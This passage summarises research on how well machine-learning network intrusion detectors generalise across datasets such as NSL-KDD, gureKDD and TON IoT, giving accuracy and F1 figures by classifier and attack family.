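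After Al-Riyami and colleagues matched the labels, a forest trained on NSL-KDD scored 0.996 on gureKDD, logistic regression 0.966 and a linear support vector machine 0.932. When trained on gureKDD and tested on NSL-KDD, they scored 0.914, 0.733 and 0.840. The high scores come mostly from normal traffic and denial of service. The same kind of forest, trained on NSL-KDD to classify attacks by family, had an F1 of 0.42 for probing, 0.05 for U2R and zero for R2L.

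Detectors sometimes recognise attacks from another network even when they were not trained on that type of attack. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) reports that detectors missed most attacks from other networks. However, a detector trained on TON IoT reached an F1 of 0.82 on botnet traffic, although its training data contained no botnets.
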